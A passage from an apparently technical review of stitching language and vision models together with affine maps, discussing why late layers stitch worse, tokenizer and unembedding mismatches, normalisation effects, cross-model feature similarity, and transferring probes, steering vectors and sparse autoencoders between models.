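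With task-loss training alone, accuracy rose steeply with depth. Mai and colleagues also tried training the stitch in two steps. They first fitted it so that the stitched model reproduced the second model's final vectors, and only then trained it on the task. These are the accuracies for DINOv2 joined to SigLIP2:

| Stitch at layer | Task loss only | Final vectors first, then task loss | Gain in percentage points |
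|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1% | 51.7% | 26.6 |
| 6 | 39.4% | 59.8% | 20.4 |
| 10 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 |
| 14 | 62.3% | 68.0% | 5.7 |
| 18 | 68.6% | 72.0% | 3.4 |
| 22 | 68.6% | 71.8% | 3.2 |

At layer 2, task-loss training did worse than a linear probe on either model alone, which scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the frozen layers that the gradient must pass through between the output and the stitch, which is the only part being trained. More than twenty frozen layers follow a stitch at layer 2, and hardly any follow one at layer 22.

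The large gains from the first training step at early positions support this explanation. But early stitches remain about 20 points behind late ones even with two steps, so training is not the whole reason. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers hold features specific to how each model was trained, and that deeper layers hold features more useful for the task. Their cross-model stitch also did better at every position than self-stitches with the same MLP in each model, so the stitch's extra capacity doesn't account for its success.

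Mathematically, we should expect language-model stitches to be easiest to train near the output too. If the stitch came after the last layer, and we ignored the final normalisation, the stitched model would consist of an affine map, the fixed unembedding and the softmax. Its cross-entropy would be convex in *W* and *b*, so training could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each frozen layer after the stitch takes the problem further from this simple case.

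Training difficulty alone would therefore produce high losses for early targets and low losses for late ones, the opposite of what Baek and colleagues observed. The difficulty may be milder in language models, which get a training signal at every token position, than in the vision models, which had only one label per image. But if it affects language models at all, their stitches into early and middle layers have higher losses than the best affine maps would, and the late drop would be larger than measured if all the stitches were well trained.

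## Output vocabularies and the last layers

Late layers that specialise in predicting the next token may still stitch well if the two models encode candidate tokens similarly. How well an affine map can convert one encoding into the other depends on the models' unembeddings and vocabularies.

### When one unembedding can stand in for another

The latest possible stitch takes A's vector after its last layer and passes it straight to B's unembedding. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the two unembeddings, *S* the matrix of the stitch and *h* A's last vector, and leave out the final normalisation and the constant *b* for now. If the models share a vocabulary, A's own logits are $U_A h$ and the stitched model's are $U_B S h$. They agree for every *h* if

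$$U_B S = U_A$$

Such an *S* exists exactly when every column of $U_A$ is a weighted sum of columns of $U_B$.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and vectors of two numbers:

$$U_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $U_B$ by *S* gives $U_A$. For *h* = (2, 0), A's logits are (2, 0, −2). The stitch turns *h* into (1, 1), and $U_B$ turns that into the same logits, so token 1 has a probability of 0.87 in both models. The stitch loses no information here, even though these vectors hold only a next-token prediction.

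Now suppose that B's vectors have only one number and $U_B$ is the single column (1, 1, −2). Whatever number the stitch passes on, tokens 1 and 2 get the same logit, so token 1's probability stays below 0.5. If A's probabilities are correct, A's expected loss at this position is 0.44, and the best possible stitch has an expected loss of 0.76.

### How close real unembeddings come

The example works neatly because two columns can express every distinction among three tokens. A language model has perhaps 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand columns. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that a model's logits always lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the model's vectors have. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) claims that two different models cannot cover the same subspace, and so proposes using the subspace to identify a model's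 owner.

So we shouldn't expect an exact *S* for separately trained models, even when B is wider than A. A model of width 2,048 can reach about 4% of the dimensions of a 50,000-token logit space, and those are very unlikely to include all the dimensions that another model uses unless training pushes both models towards the same ones.

There is some reason to think next-token prediction explains why late layers stitch worse than middle layers. *All or None* (2024) starts from a known theorem that if two models of equal width give identical next-token probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, they differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem doesn't cover real models, whose predictions agree only roughly. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) raises the possibility that natural text has no clean low-dimensional structure.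 Every model would then have to approximate, and models of different widths might do so differently.

Lee, Weber and colleagues compared unembeddings directly in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025). For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair among 20,000 tokens, then correlated these similarities across models with the same tokenizer. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, despite the models' different widths, but low within Gemma 2. In the Llama 3 models with separate input and output matrices, only the output matrices matched those of the other models, as one would expect if the shared prediction task causes the similarity.

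They also fitted a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's by least squares, which is the same as finding the *S* that brings $U_B S$ closest to $U_A$. They used the map to transfer steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour when added to the residual stream. Vectors from smaller Llama 3 models could steer the 8-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging but not a strict test, since steering needs only a few directions to transfer and a good prediction may need hundreds.

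### Late-to-late stitches with one tokenizer

Stitches from one model's late layers to another's should therefore work fairly well when the models share a vocabulary and the second model is wide enough. Baek and colleagues' equal-depth results for Pythia and OPT are consistent with this prediction but too general to confirm it for the last layers.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *NinaXander*. They joined a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to RWKV, a recurrent language model of similar size. Both models have 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer. The map between them was a small nonlinear network, trained to reconstruct internal vectors rather than to lower the prediction error. Kotama and colleagues also passed each model's vectors through the same network and back into the model they came from. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy,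 a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Layers run before the join | RWKV into Pythia | RWKV into itself | Pythia into RWKV | Pythia into itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 59.0% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| 17 | 48.6% | 54.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 59.4% |

The intact Pythia scores 65.3% and the intact RWKV 61.8%. From Pythia into RWKV, a late join does about as well as an early one, so a late drop is evidently not inevitable at equal depth. In this direction, an affine map comes within about two points of the nonlinear network at every depth. From RWKV into Pythia, accuracy falls by 12.6 points from the earliest join to the latest. But it also falls by 10.6 points when RWKV feeds into itself, so most of that decline may come from the difficulty of reconstructing RWKV's later vectors rather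 than from a mismatch with Pythia. The latest join still leaves seven layers to run, so the experiment doesn't test the layers where prediction is most specialised.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted an affine map from one model's final vectors to another's by direct matching, then generated text with the second model's frozen unembedding. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through Llama-3-8B's unembedding. Llama scored 58% by itself and 48% through Qwen's. This asymmetry fits the spanning condition, because Qwen's vectors are narrower than Llama's (3,584 numbers against 4,096). The evidence is weak, though, because in another run of the same experiment Llama scored 58% through Qwen's unembedding, with no loss.

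Open-ended answers are a harder test because the stitched model must choose among all tokens at every step. Two language models graded these answers from 1 to 10. Intact models of 7 billion parameters or more mostly scored between 6.5 and 7.1.

| Source of the vectors | Unembedding | Tokens that match on the same text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 4.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% | 4.13 |
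| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | 67.2% | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 22.7% | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.83 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 1.06 |

The last two rows count against the prediction, because the text is incoherent even though the tokenizers are identical and the map goes from a small model to a much larger one. Gorbett and Jana conclude that small models lack the representational capacity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-270M scores 3.40 with its own unembedding.

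The fitting method may be part of the cause. Direct matching requires the map to turn a small model's vectors into a large model's vectors, including distinctions that the small model does not make. Solving $U_B S = U_A$ would only require the map to preserve the small model's own predictions, which is much easier. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on these pairs.

Gorbett and Jana also report that maps between layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth gave 0% accuracy, and conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But as they describe the test, they passed the mapped vectors directly to the second model's unembedding, skipping its remaining layers. Even a perfect copy of Llama's own layer-16 vector would probably fail that test. So the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary stitches between middle layers work, such as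 the one Chen and colleagues made between two GPT-2 models.

### When the tokenizers differ

Among 23 pairs of larger models, Gorbett and Jana found that the share of matching tokens correlated strongly with the quality of the text (r = 0.898). The two rows for Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B show that other factors matter too, since the share is the same in both directions but the scores are very different. All the failures they list among larger models involve an unembedding from Gemma or Mistral, so something else about those models could be responsible.

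Still, different tokenizers could plausibly cause trouble in late layers. Suppose the text is "The capital of Spain is", and A splits " Madrid" into " Mad" and "rid" while B has a single token for it. At "is", A only has to predict " Mad". Its last vector can do this perfectly without encoding whether the word will be " Madrid" or " Madagascar", because A doesn't have to predict the rest of the word until the next position. B has to predict the whole word at "is", and a stitch can't supply the answer if A's last vector doesn't contain it.

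The reverse case, where A has the single token and B splits the word, is easier. The stitch has to produce the probability of " Mad", which is roughly the sum of A's probabilities for all tokens that begin that way. The logarithm of a sum is not an affine function of the logits, so the stitch can still only approximate this probability, though it should come close when one token dominates.

Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give an example in which A's prediction is misleading. Llama 3 has a single token for "122". When a prompt ends in "111+11=12", with "12" as the last token, the model will never predict "2", because text containing "122" would have used the longer token. A model that reads one character at a time should predict "2" there. Llama computes the probability of "122" at the position before "12",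 and a stitch that handles each position separately cannot move that information forward. B's attention might, but few layers remain to do this when the stitch feeds into a late layer of B.

Phan and colleagues worked out how to convert such probabilities correctly. If both tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and B's vocabulary is an earlier stage of A's, the conversion is exact and needs only a small, fixed number of runs of A per token. In the general case, an exact answer requires combining A's probabilities for many token sequences, and one vector and one matrix will not usually be enough for that.

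Late source layers may therefore lose more than middle ones when the tokenizers differ. Pal and colleagues could decode the token after next more easily from the middle of a model than from near its end. A middle-layer vector at "is" may still contain "rid", while the last-layer vector may contain mostly " Mad". This hypothesis can't explain a drop between two Pythia models, because they share a tokenizer.

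Recent methods for mapping vectors between tokenizers mostly work around the problem:

- Gorbett and Jana pair each token with the token in the other model that ends at the same character or just after it. One of the two vectors may then come from a point further along in the text.
- *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) compares the models over segments whose boundaries both tokenizers share, and treats predicting the next segment as predicting its first token.
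- *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) averages the vectors over a whole piece of program code before fitting a linear map. This removes the question of position, and with it any prediction tied to a position.

A direct test would sort the existing stitched models' test positions into two groups: those where both tokenizers have a boundary and the next token is the same string in both vocabularies, and all the others. If tokenizer mismatch contributes to the late drop between families, the drop should be smaller in the matching group. This would also separate out the unusual targets that Baek and colleagues' rule sometimes produces.

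### Normalisation and confidence

The condition $U_B S = U_A$ leaves out the final normalisation, which fixes the length of the vector before the unembedding. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the vectors that reach the unembedding as lying on a sphere. A stitch placed before the normalisation therefore can't change B's confidence by scaling its own output.

In the invented example, suppose both models divide each vector by the root of its mean square. A's vector (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), which gives token 1 a probability of 0.77. The stitched vector (1, 1) doesn't change, because its root mean square is already 1, and it gives token 1 a probability of 0.87. The stitched model ranks the tokens correctly but is overconfident. If A's probabilities are right, the stitched model's loss is about 0.04 higher than A's.

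B could avoid this if its vectors had a third number that the unembedding multiplied by zero. The stitch could then output (1, 1, 2). The third number takes up part of the fixed length, so normalisation shrinks the other two to 0.71 each, and token 1 gets 0.77 as it should.

Real models contain neurons that work much like this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. This lengthens the vector, so normalisation scales everything else down and the prediction becomes less confident.

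To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time to its average activity and measured the change in the loss, then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's scale constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. Unlike the suppression neurons described earlier, which lower the scores of particular tokens, entropy neurons change the model's confidence but rarely its top choice. Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which shift the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

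These neurons give a late stitch more ways to fail. If it enters just before B's last layer, B's entropy neurons receive vectors slightly unlike those they were trained on and may set the wrong confidence. If it enters after that layer, those neurons don't run, so the stitch has to carry A's confidence adjustment into directions that B's unembedding maps to almost zero. An *S* computed only from the two unembeddings is unlikely to do this, because $U_A$ also maps the directions that carry A's adjustment to almost zero. Training *S* on the task loss encourages it, since cross-entropy penalises misplaced confidence.

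Gorbett and Jana found that fitting their map before or after the final normalisation gave exactly the same accuracy. This suggests that the choice doesn't affect the ranking of the answers, but accuracy doesn't measure errors of confidence. One could measure those by multiplying all of a stitched model's logits by a single number, chosen to minimise the loss on separate text. Any part of the late drop that this removed would be due to errors of confidence, and would not be evidence that the late layers of the two models predict different next tokens.

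## Whether models resemble each other less in late layers

When two models are stitched at equal depth, a shift to next-token prediction can explain why late layers stitch worse only if the models carry out their late stage differently. Several groups have compared different models layer by layer, mostly for other reasons. Most of these comparisons support the claim that the middle layers of one model match the late layers of another poorly. The evidence is mixed on whether late layers match each other less well than middle layers do, and the answer may depend on whether the two models are predicting the same next token.

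### Which layers correspond

Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether a deep model computes things that a shallow one cannot, or spreads the same computation over more layers. They used two Qwen 2.5 models with the same tokenizer, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the smaller model's vector to the larger model's and measured the relative error

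$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}}\rVert}$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer *m* of the small model to layer *l* of the large one. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and always predicting a vector of zeros gives an error of 1.

Csordás and colleagues show the errors as a heat map without quoting values. The errors are smallest along the diagonal, which means that a layer three quarters of the way through the large model is easiest to predict from a layer about three quarters of the way through the small one. They conclude that the large model is a stretched-out version of the small one. If its extra layers did something entirely new, some of them should have had no good match in the small model.

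The diagonal pattern only weakly supports the claim about middle and late layers, because almost any two networks whose vectors change gradually with depth would produce it. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) reports the same pattern. A diagonal means that a late layer's best match is a late layer in the other network, but those two layers could still match less closely than two middle layers.

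The errors along the diagonal may not show whether models resemble each other less in late layers. Each error is relative to the length of the whole vector, so a few very large coordinates, like those in Pythia-12B, could dominate it. Csordás and colleagues mention that some ranges of layers are easier to predict than others, but the same problem could affect that comparison.

A similarity score for whole vectors could also easily miss a change in what the late layers do. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the size of each layer's addition with the size of the residual stream it joins. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The additions changed direction at about the same depth. They pointed partly against the stream through much of the first half, which suggests that layers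 were erasing features, and along it after the middle. Successive vectors in the second half are therefore quite similar, even though the small differences between them matter a lot for the prediction.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) measures each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three-dimensional space. In language models, the intrinsic dimension is far below the number of coordinates in each vector, and it peaks in the intermediate layers. The peak is much lower for random text and absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

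At their peaks, different models predict each other's representations. The peak representations do not predict those in later layers or the initial representation of the input. This failure is stronger evidence for a mismatch between middle and late layers than the Qwen diagonal, which shows only a better match elsewhere. It suggests that late layers rearrange what they keep from the middle layers or add something new. If they only discarded information, one might expect the richer middle representations to predict the poorer late ones. The result does not show whether the late layers of two models predict each other.

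### Comparing the features themselves

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to testing that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a list of many thousands:

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

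Here *σ* is a nonlinear function. Training keeps most entries of *f* at zero while making $\hat h$ as close to *h* as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that represents one feature. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as the names of months.

Lan and colleagues ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. They then measured how similarly the two models arrange the directions of these paired features.

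Their main measure was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It first reduces each set of vectors to its main directions of variation, which removes noise. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each set, along which the values correlate most strongly, and repeats this for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. The score is the average of these correlations. A high score means that a linear map could carry most of one model's feature directions to their counterparts in the other model, which is close to what an affine stitch has to do.

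In Lan and colleagues' comparison, middle layers scored higher than early or late ones. Layer 11 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. Baek and colleagues used CKA to compare family trees, which were also most alike in early-to-middle layers.

There is direct evidence that late layers at similar depths in different models resemble each other less than middle layers do. Late layers still correspond across models, though. For example, the last layer of Pythia-70M was more similar to the later layers of Pythia-160M than to that model's earlier layers.

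The text gives a late-layer score for only one comparison, which is harder to use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 at layer 25 of 32. The software library that supplied the autoencoders had only one for Llama 3 at the time, so there is no middle-layer score for this pair. The two autoencoders also differed in size and nonlinear function, and only 7% of the feature pairs passed the filters. Those pairs had an average activity correlation of 0.66, so many late features in the two models respond to much the same tokens even though the models arrange their directions differently.

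The filters could affect the comparison between depths. A middle-layer feature for emotions responds to words such as "rage" in both models, so the pair passes. A late feature that promotes verbs ending in "-ing" responds to whatever comes before such a verb, such as "is", "keep" or "without". The five strongest tokens might differ between the models even if both features have the same function. The remaining pairs may therefore not represent the late layers well, though it's unclear whether this raises or lowers the late layers' score. Lan and colleagues suggest that later features may be too specific or complex to match.

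### What happens when one model runs on the other's vectors

Chen and colleagues provide the most relevant stitching results, because they joined three pairs of models in both directions and one of the joins was late. They fitted an affine map up from the smaller model and another down from the larger one. Both use direct matching, with its tendency to penalise errors that the next layers would ignore. The training loss also includes an inversion penalty, which rewards the two maps for undoing each other. With $T_\uparrow$ and $T_\downarrow$ for the maps, it is

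$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\rVert^2$$

up to constant factors, and they set α to 1. They chose a layer in the smaller model more or less freely and joined it to the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score, this time computed from the two models' vectors for the same tokens.

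In the table, depth is the share of each model's layers that come before the join. The percentages compare the stitched model's loss with that of the intact model that supplies the layers after the join. The absolute increase in loss is in brackets.

| Models | Depth of the join | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 0.50 and 0.33 | +27% (0.85) | +17% (0.61) |
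| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 0.50 and 0.42 | +11% (0.31) | +9.1% (0.28) |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 0.77 and 0.79 | +39% (0.92) | +8.3% (0.21) |

The 39% is weak evidence of a late drop at equal depth, because the three rows differ in family, size, training data and vocabulary as well as in depth. Chen and colleagues also used passages of 128 tokens for Gemma and 512 for the others, to save computation. The percentages exaggerate the contrast too, because the intact Gemma-2-9B has a low loss. In absolute terms, the Pythia stitch, which enters the larger model a third of the way through, raises the loss almost as much as the Gemma stitch.

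Stitching in the reverse direction, from the larger model to the smaller, gives the best evidence that depth alone isn't responsible. It joins the same two late layers, but the Gemma pair has the smallest increase of the three pairs. The upward stitch's failure must therefore depend on which model supplies the vectors and which one finishes the computation. The larger model's vectors have 3,584 numbers and the smaller model's have 2,304, so the downward map can discard what the smaller model doesn't use, while the upward map has to supply features that the smaller model may never have computed.

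The upward Gemma stitch has a loss of 3.28, worse than either intact model (2.52 for the smaller and 2.36 for the larger), while the GPT-2 stitch did about as well as its smaller model alone. The upward Gemma map does not destroy information, because when Chen and colleagues mapped Gemma-2-2B's vectors up and straight back down, then let Gemma-2-2B finish, the loss was 2.53, almost the same as the intact model's.

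The vector that enters the larger model therefore still contains nearly everything the smaller model needs for its own prediction, but the last nine layers of Gemma-2-9B can't make good use of it. The inversion penalty may have contributed to this, since it encourages the stitch to keep information somewhere in the vector, even along directions that the larger model ignores. Training on the task loss could probably move that information to where those nine layers would use it, but these results don't include a stitch trained that way.

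Each pair has only one join, so none of them shows how the loss changes with depth. The partner layer was also a favourable one every time, because it was chosen using SVCCA. These results therefore give little support to the idea that models generally resemble each other less in late layers, and the downward Gemma stitch is a fairly clear example of two late layers that fit together well.

### Matching layers by their predictions

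If late layers mainly predict the next token, one could look for good places to stitch by comparing predictions directly. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, do this to build models of intermediate size from existing ones. They train a linear probe on each layer to produce the model's output, which is an image class in most of their experiments and the next token in one. For a join that leaves A after layer *i* and enters B after layer *j*, the score is

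$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_i^A \,\Vert\, P_j^B)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P_j^B \,\Vert\, P_{j+1}^B)}$$

where $P_i^A$ is the distribution that the probe gives at layer *i* of A, and both divergences are averages over many inputs. Lower is better. The numerator is small if the two layers already support similar predictions. The denominator is large if B's next layer changes the prediction a lot, and Sanyal and colleagues argue that such a layer can also absorb a mismatch.

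Suppose the models' predictions diverge by 0.2 at one join and B's next layer shifts the prediction by 0.4, which gives a score of 0.5. At another join, the divergence is 0.1 but B's next layer shifts the prediction by only 0.05, which gives a score of 2. The method rates the first join as better, even though the predictions there are further apart.

In a family of vision transformers that classify images, this score correlated strongly with the accuracy that the stitched networks lost (r = 0.84), while CKA correlated only weakly (r = 0.28). The divergences were generally lowest between blocks at similar depths and high when a shallow block of a small network fed a deep block of a larger one. One would expect this mismatch if the stitched network skipped computation.

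Sanyal and colleagues ran a small test on language models. They joined the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the later layers of the 3B model, and compared their way of choosing layers with a rule based on counting layers. They scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their stitched model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.593, and one with 1.6 billion built by the layer-counting rule scored 0.576. For the larger pair, the scores were 0.645 and 0.631. They fine-tuned all these models after stitching, so the scores also reflect how well the joined layers adapted to each other.

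These results make it plausible that agreement about the output helps layers fit together, which would favour late joins between models that make similar predictions. The score doesn't measure whether late layers are similar in other respects. Its numerator would be zero for two layers that agreed perfectly on the next token but had nothing else in common.

### Models that start from the same weights

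Every comparison so far has had to work around the unrelated coordinates of separately trained models. Models with a common ancestor don't have this problem. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so a direction that represented "plural noun" at layer 17 will probably still represent it afterwards, and layer 18 of the original model can still use it. One can therefore run the first layers of one version and then the remaining layers of the other, with no stitching layer between them.

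This avoids several problems with ordinary stitches. There is no map to train, so the result can't be poor because of bad training or good because the map learned a shortcut. Stitching at equal depth also leaves out no layers. However, the similarity is inherited, so it doesn't show whether separately trained models develop similar late layers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used such stitches to study post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Its stitching experiments used OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which both have 32 layers and published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage of post-training. Laubrock joined base and fine-tuned checkpoints at various depths and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on 40 texts. Perplexity stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for all the Apertus stitches and between 8.2 and 9.4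 for all the OLMo ones. The loss varied by at most about 0.11 for Apertus and 0.14 for OLMo, so none of the joins, early or late, did much damage.

A second test did find a difference that grows with depth, but only at one kind of position. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock trained probes for authorship on one checkpoint's vectors, tested them on the other's, and reported the results as *d′*, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. At a *d′* of 1, a random AI text scores higher than a random human text 76% of the time, and at a *d′* of 2, it does so 92% of the time.

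| Where the probe was trained and tested | Average loss in *d′* when moved to the other checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Tokens of the text being judged | at most 0.15 at every depth |
| Last token of the prompt, where the answer comes next | 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers |

The two checkpoints' late layers diverged at the last token of the prompt, where they output a verdict that post-training had changed. The layers stayed similar at the tokens of the text, where both checkpoints predict more or less ordinary German, presumably in similar ways. One would expect this if late layers largely serve to predict the next token.

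The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. Many of the probes on the text already had the highest measurable score, so a small loss would not show. For the short chat messages, where most probes scored below that maximum, the largest loss was still only 0.16. But the probes on the text also averaged over all its tokens, which could make them more robust than probes on a single position.

Brown and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT copies fit the same pattern. They also started from the same weights, and stitching them at late layers did serious damage only when the two copies solved the task differently.

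Laubrock's stitches also reveal a weakness in every comparison of vectors by depth, which can miss the layers that cause a change in performance. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus separated the two groups with a *d′* of 0.43, and supervised fine-tuning lowered this to −0.04. The drop seems to come from the first 8 layers, even though the probes stopped transferring in the upper layers. *d′* was −0.50 when only the first 8 layers came from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 from the base model, and 0.59 when the sources were swapped.

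The early layers were therefore enough to produce the change, although both hybrids overshot the models they came from, so combining the models also has its own effects. The residual stream passes the output of early layers on to later ones, so something two models' early layers do can make their vectors differ most in the late layers. A low similarity score near the output doesn't prove that the late layers compute different things.

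### Choosing a layer for transfer

The choice of layer matters in practice because a stitch can transfer tools for interpretation or control from one model to another. Chen and colleagues transferred three such tools. The map from the smaller model A up to the larger model B is $W_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow$, and the map down is $W_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$.

- A **probe** scores the smaller model's vector as $w \cdot h_A$. Applied to the larger model's vector after mapping it down, it gives $w \cdot (W_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow)$, which equals $(W_\downarrow^\top w) \cdot h_B$ plus a constant. So $W_\downarrow^\top w$ is a probe for the larger model.
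- A **steering vector**, which one adds to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, is commonly the average vector on texts that show the behaviour minus the average on texts that don't. The constant cancels in that subtraction, so the transferred vector is $W_\uparrow v$.
- For a **sparse autoencoder**, one maps the larger model's vector down, runs the smaller model's autoencoder and maps the result back up. The maps are affine, so the whole chain is itself an autoencoder for the larger model. It can only write in as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which for the Gemma pair is 2,304 out of 3,584.

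Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained near the middle of Pythia-70M worked about as well on Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself, at least when they used the whole activation vector.

When autoencoders were transferred, the share of variance they failed to explain rose from 0.17 to 0.52 between the Pythia models, from 0.11 to 0.39 between the GPT-2 models and from 0.21 to 0.42 between the Gemma models. The late stitch did no worse than the others on this measure. A transferred autoencoder is still a useful starting point for training a new one. For Pythia, it cut the computation needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30–50%, even counting the computation used for the stitch.

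Chen and colleagues tested steering at the late Gemma join. They tried to make the models answer English prompts in another language, and these are some of the results for the larger model:

| Language | Answers in that language, with the larger model's own vector | With the vector from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
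| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

All of these vectors passed through the same map between the same two layers, so depth cannot explain why German transferred and Greek did not. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the web-page dataset Chen and colleagues used to train the map. That dataset presumably contained too little Greek for the map to learn where Gemma-2-9B represents it. The French comparison is less informative because its baseline, the larger model's own vector, hardly worked.

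For features of meaning, a pair of middle layers is still the best starting point. Lan and colleagues found that feature directions were most similar in those layers, and that concepts such as emotions and calendar terms matched best there. Some features will not transfer even between middle layers. In the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues found that features of sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features of content tended to transfer either very well or badly. Steering also requires enough later layers to act on the change, though the German result shows that the last fifth of the model can be enough.

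SVCCA can match a chosen layer in one model to a layer in the other with little compute. Without SVCCA, a layer at the same relative depth is a reasonable guess. A score like the one in *KLAS* only compares predictions, so it is better suited to building a stitched model than to transferring a concept. Late layers make more sense for features about the next token, as long as the two models share a tokenizer.

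Laubrock's results suggest that a probe on the tokens of a text can transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version at almost any depth without a map. A probe on the position just before the answer should come from a lower layer or be retrained for the new version.

That position also causes problems when stitching between separately trained models. Chen and colleagues got weak results when they tried to transfer vectors that make a chat model follow formatting instructions. They had computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, which follows special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. These special tokens don't occur in ordinary web text, so the stitch had not been trained on them. Before trying a different layer, it is worth checking that the stitch was trained on the kind of position the probe or vector comes from.

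## Whether late layers lose high-level concepts

Baek and colleagues infer that late layers predict the next token instead of forming high-level concepts. Even if late layers specialise in prediction, they may still contain those concepts. Testing whether they do requires examining what information late-layer vectors contain.

### Absent or hard to read

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes. Their accuracy often peaks in the middle of a model and then declines, as it did in the Word-in-Context task. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy for semantic relations peaks in the middle layers of Llama3-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar decline for probes that separate true statements from false ones, and notes that the information may have disappeared or just stopped being linearly separable.

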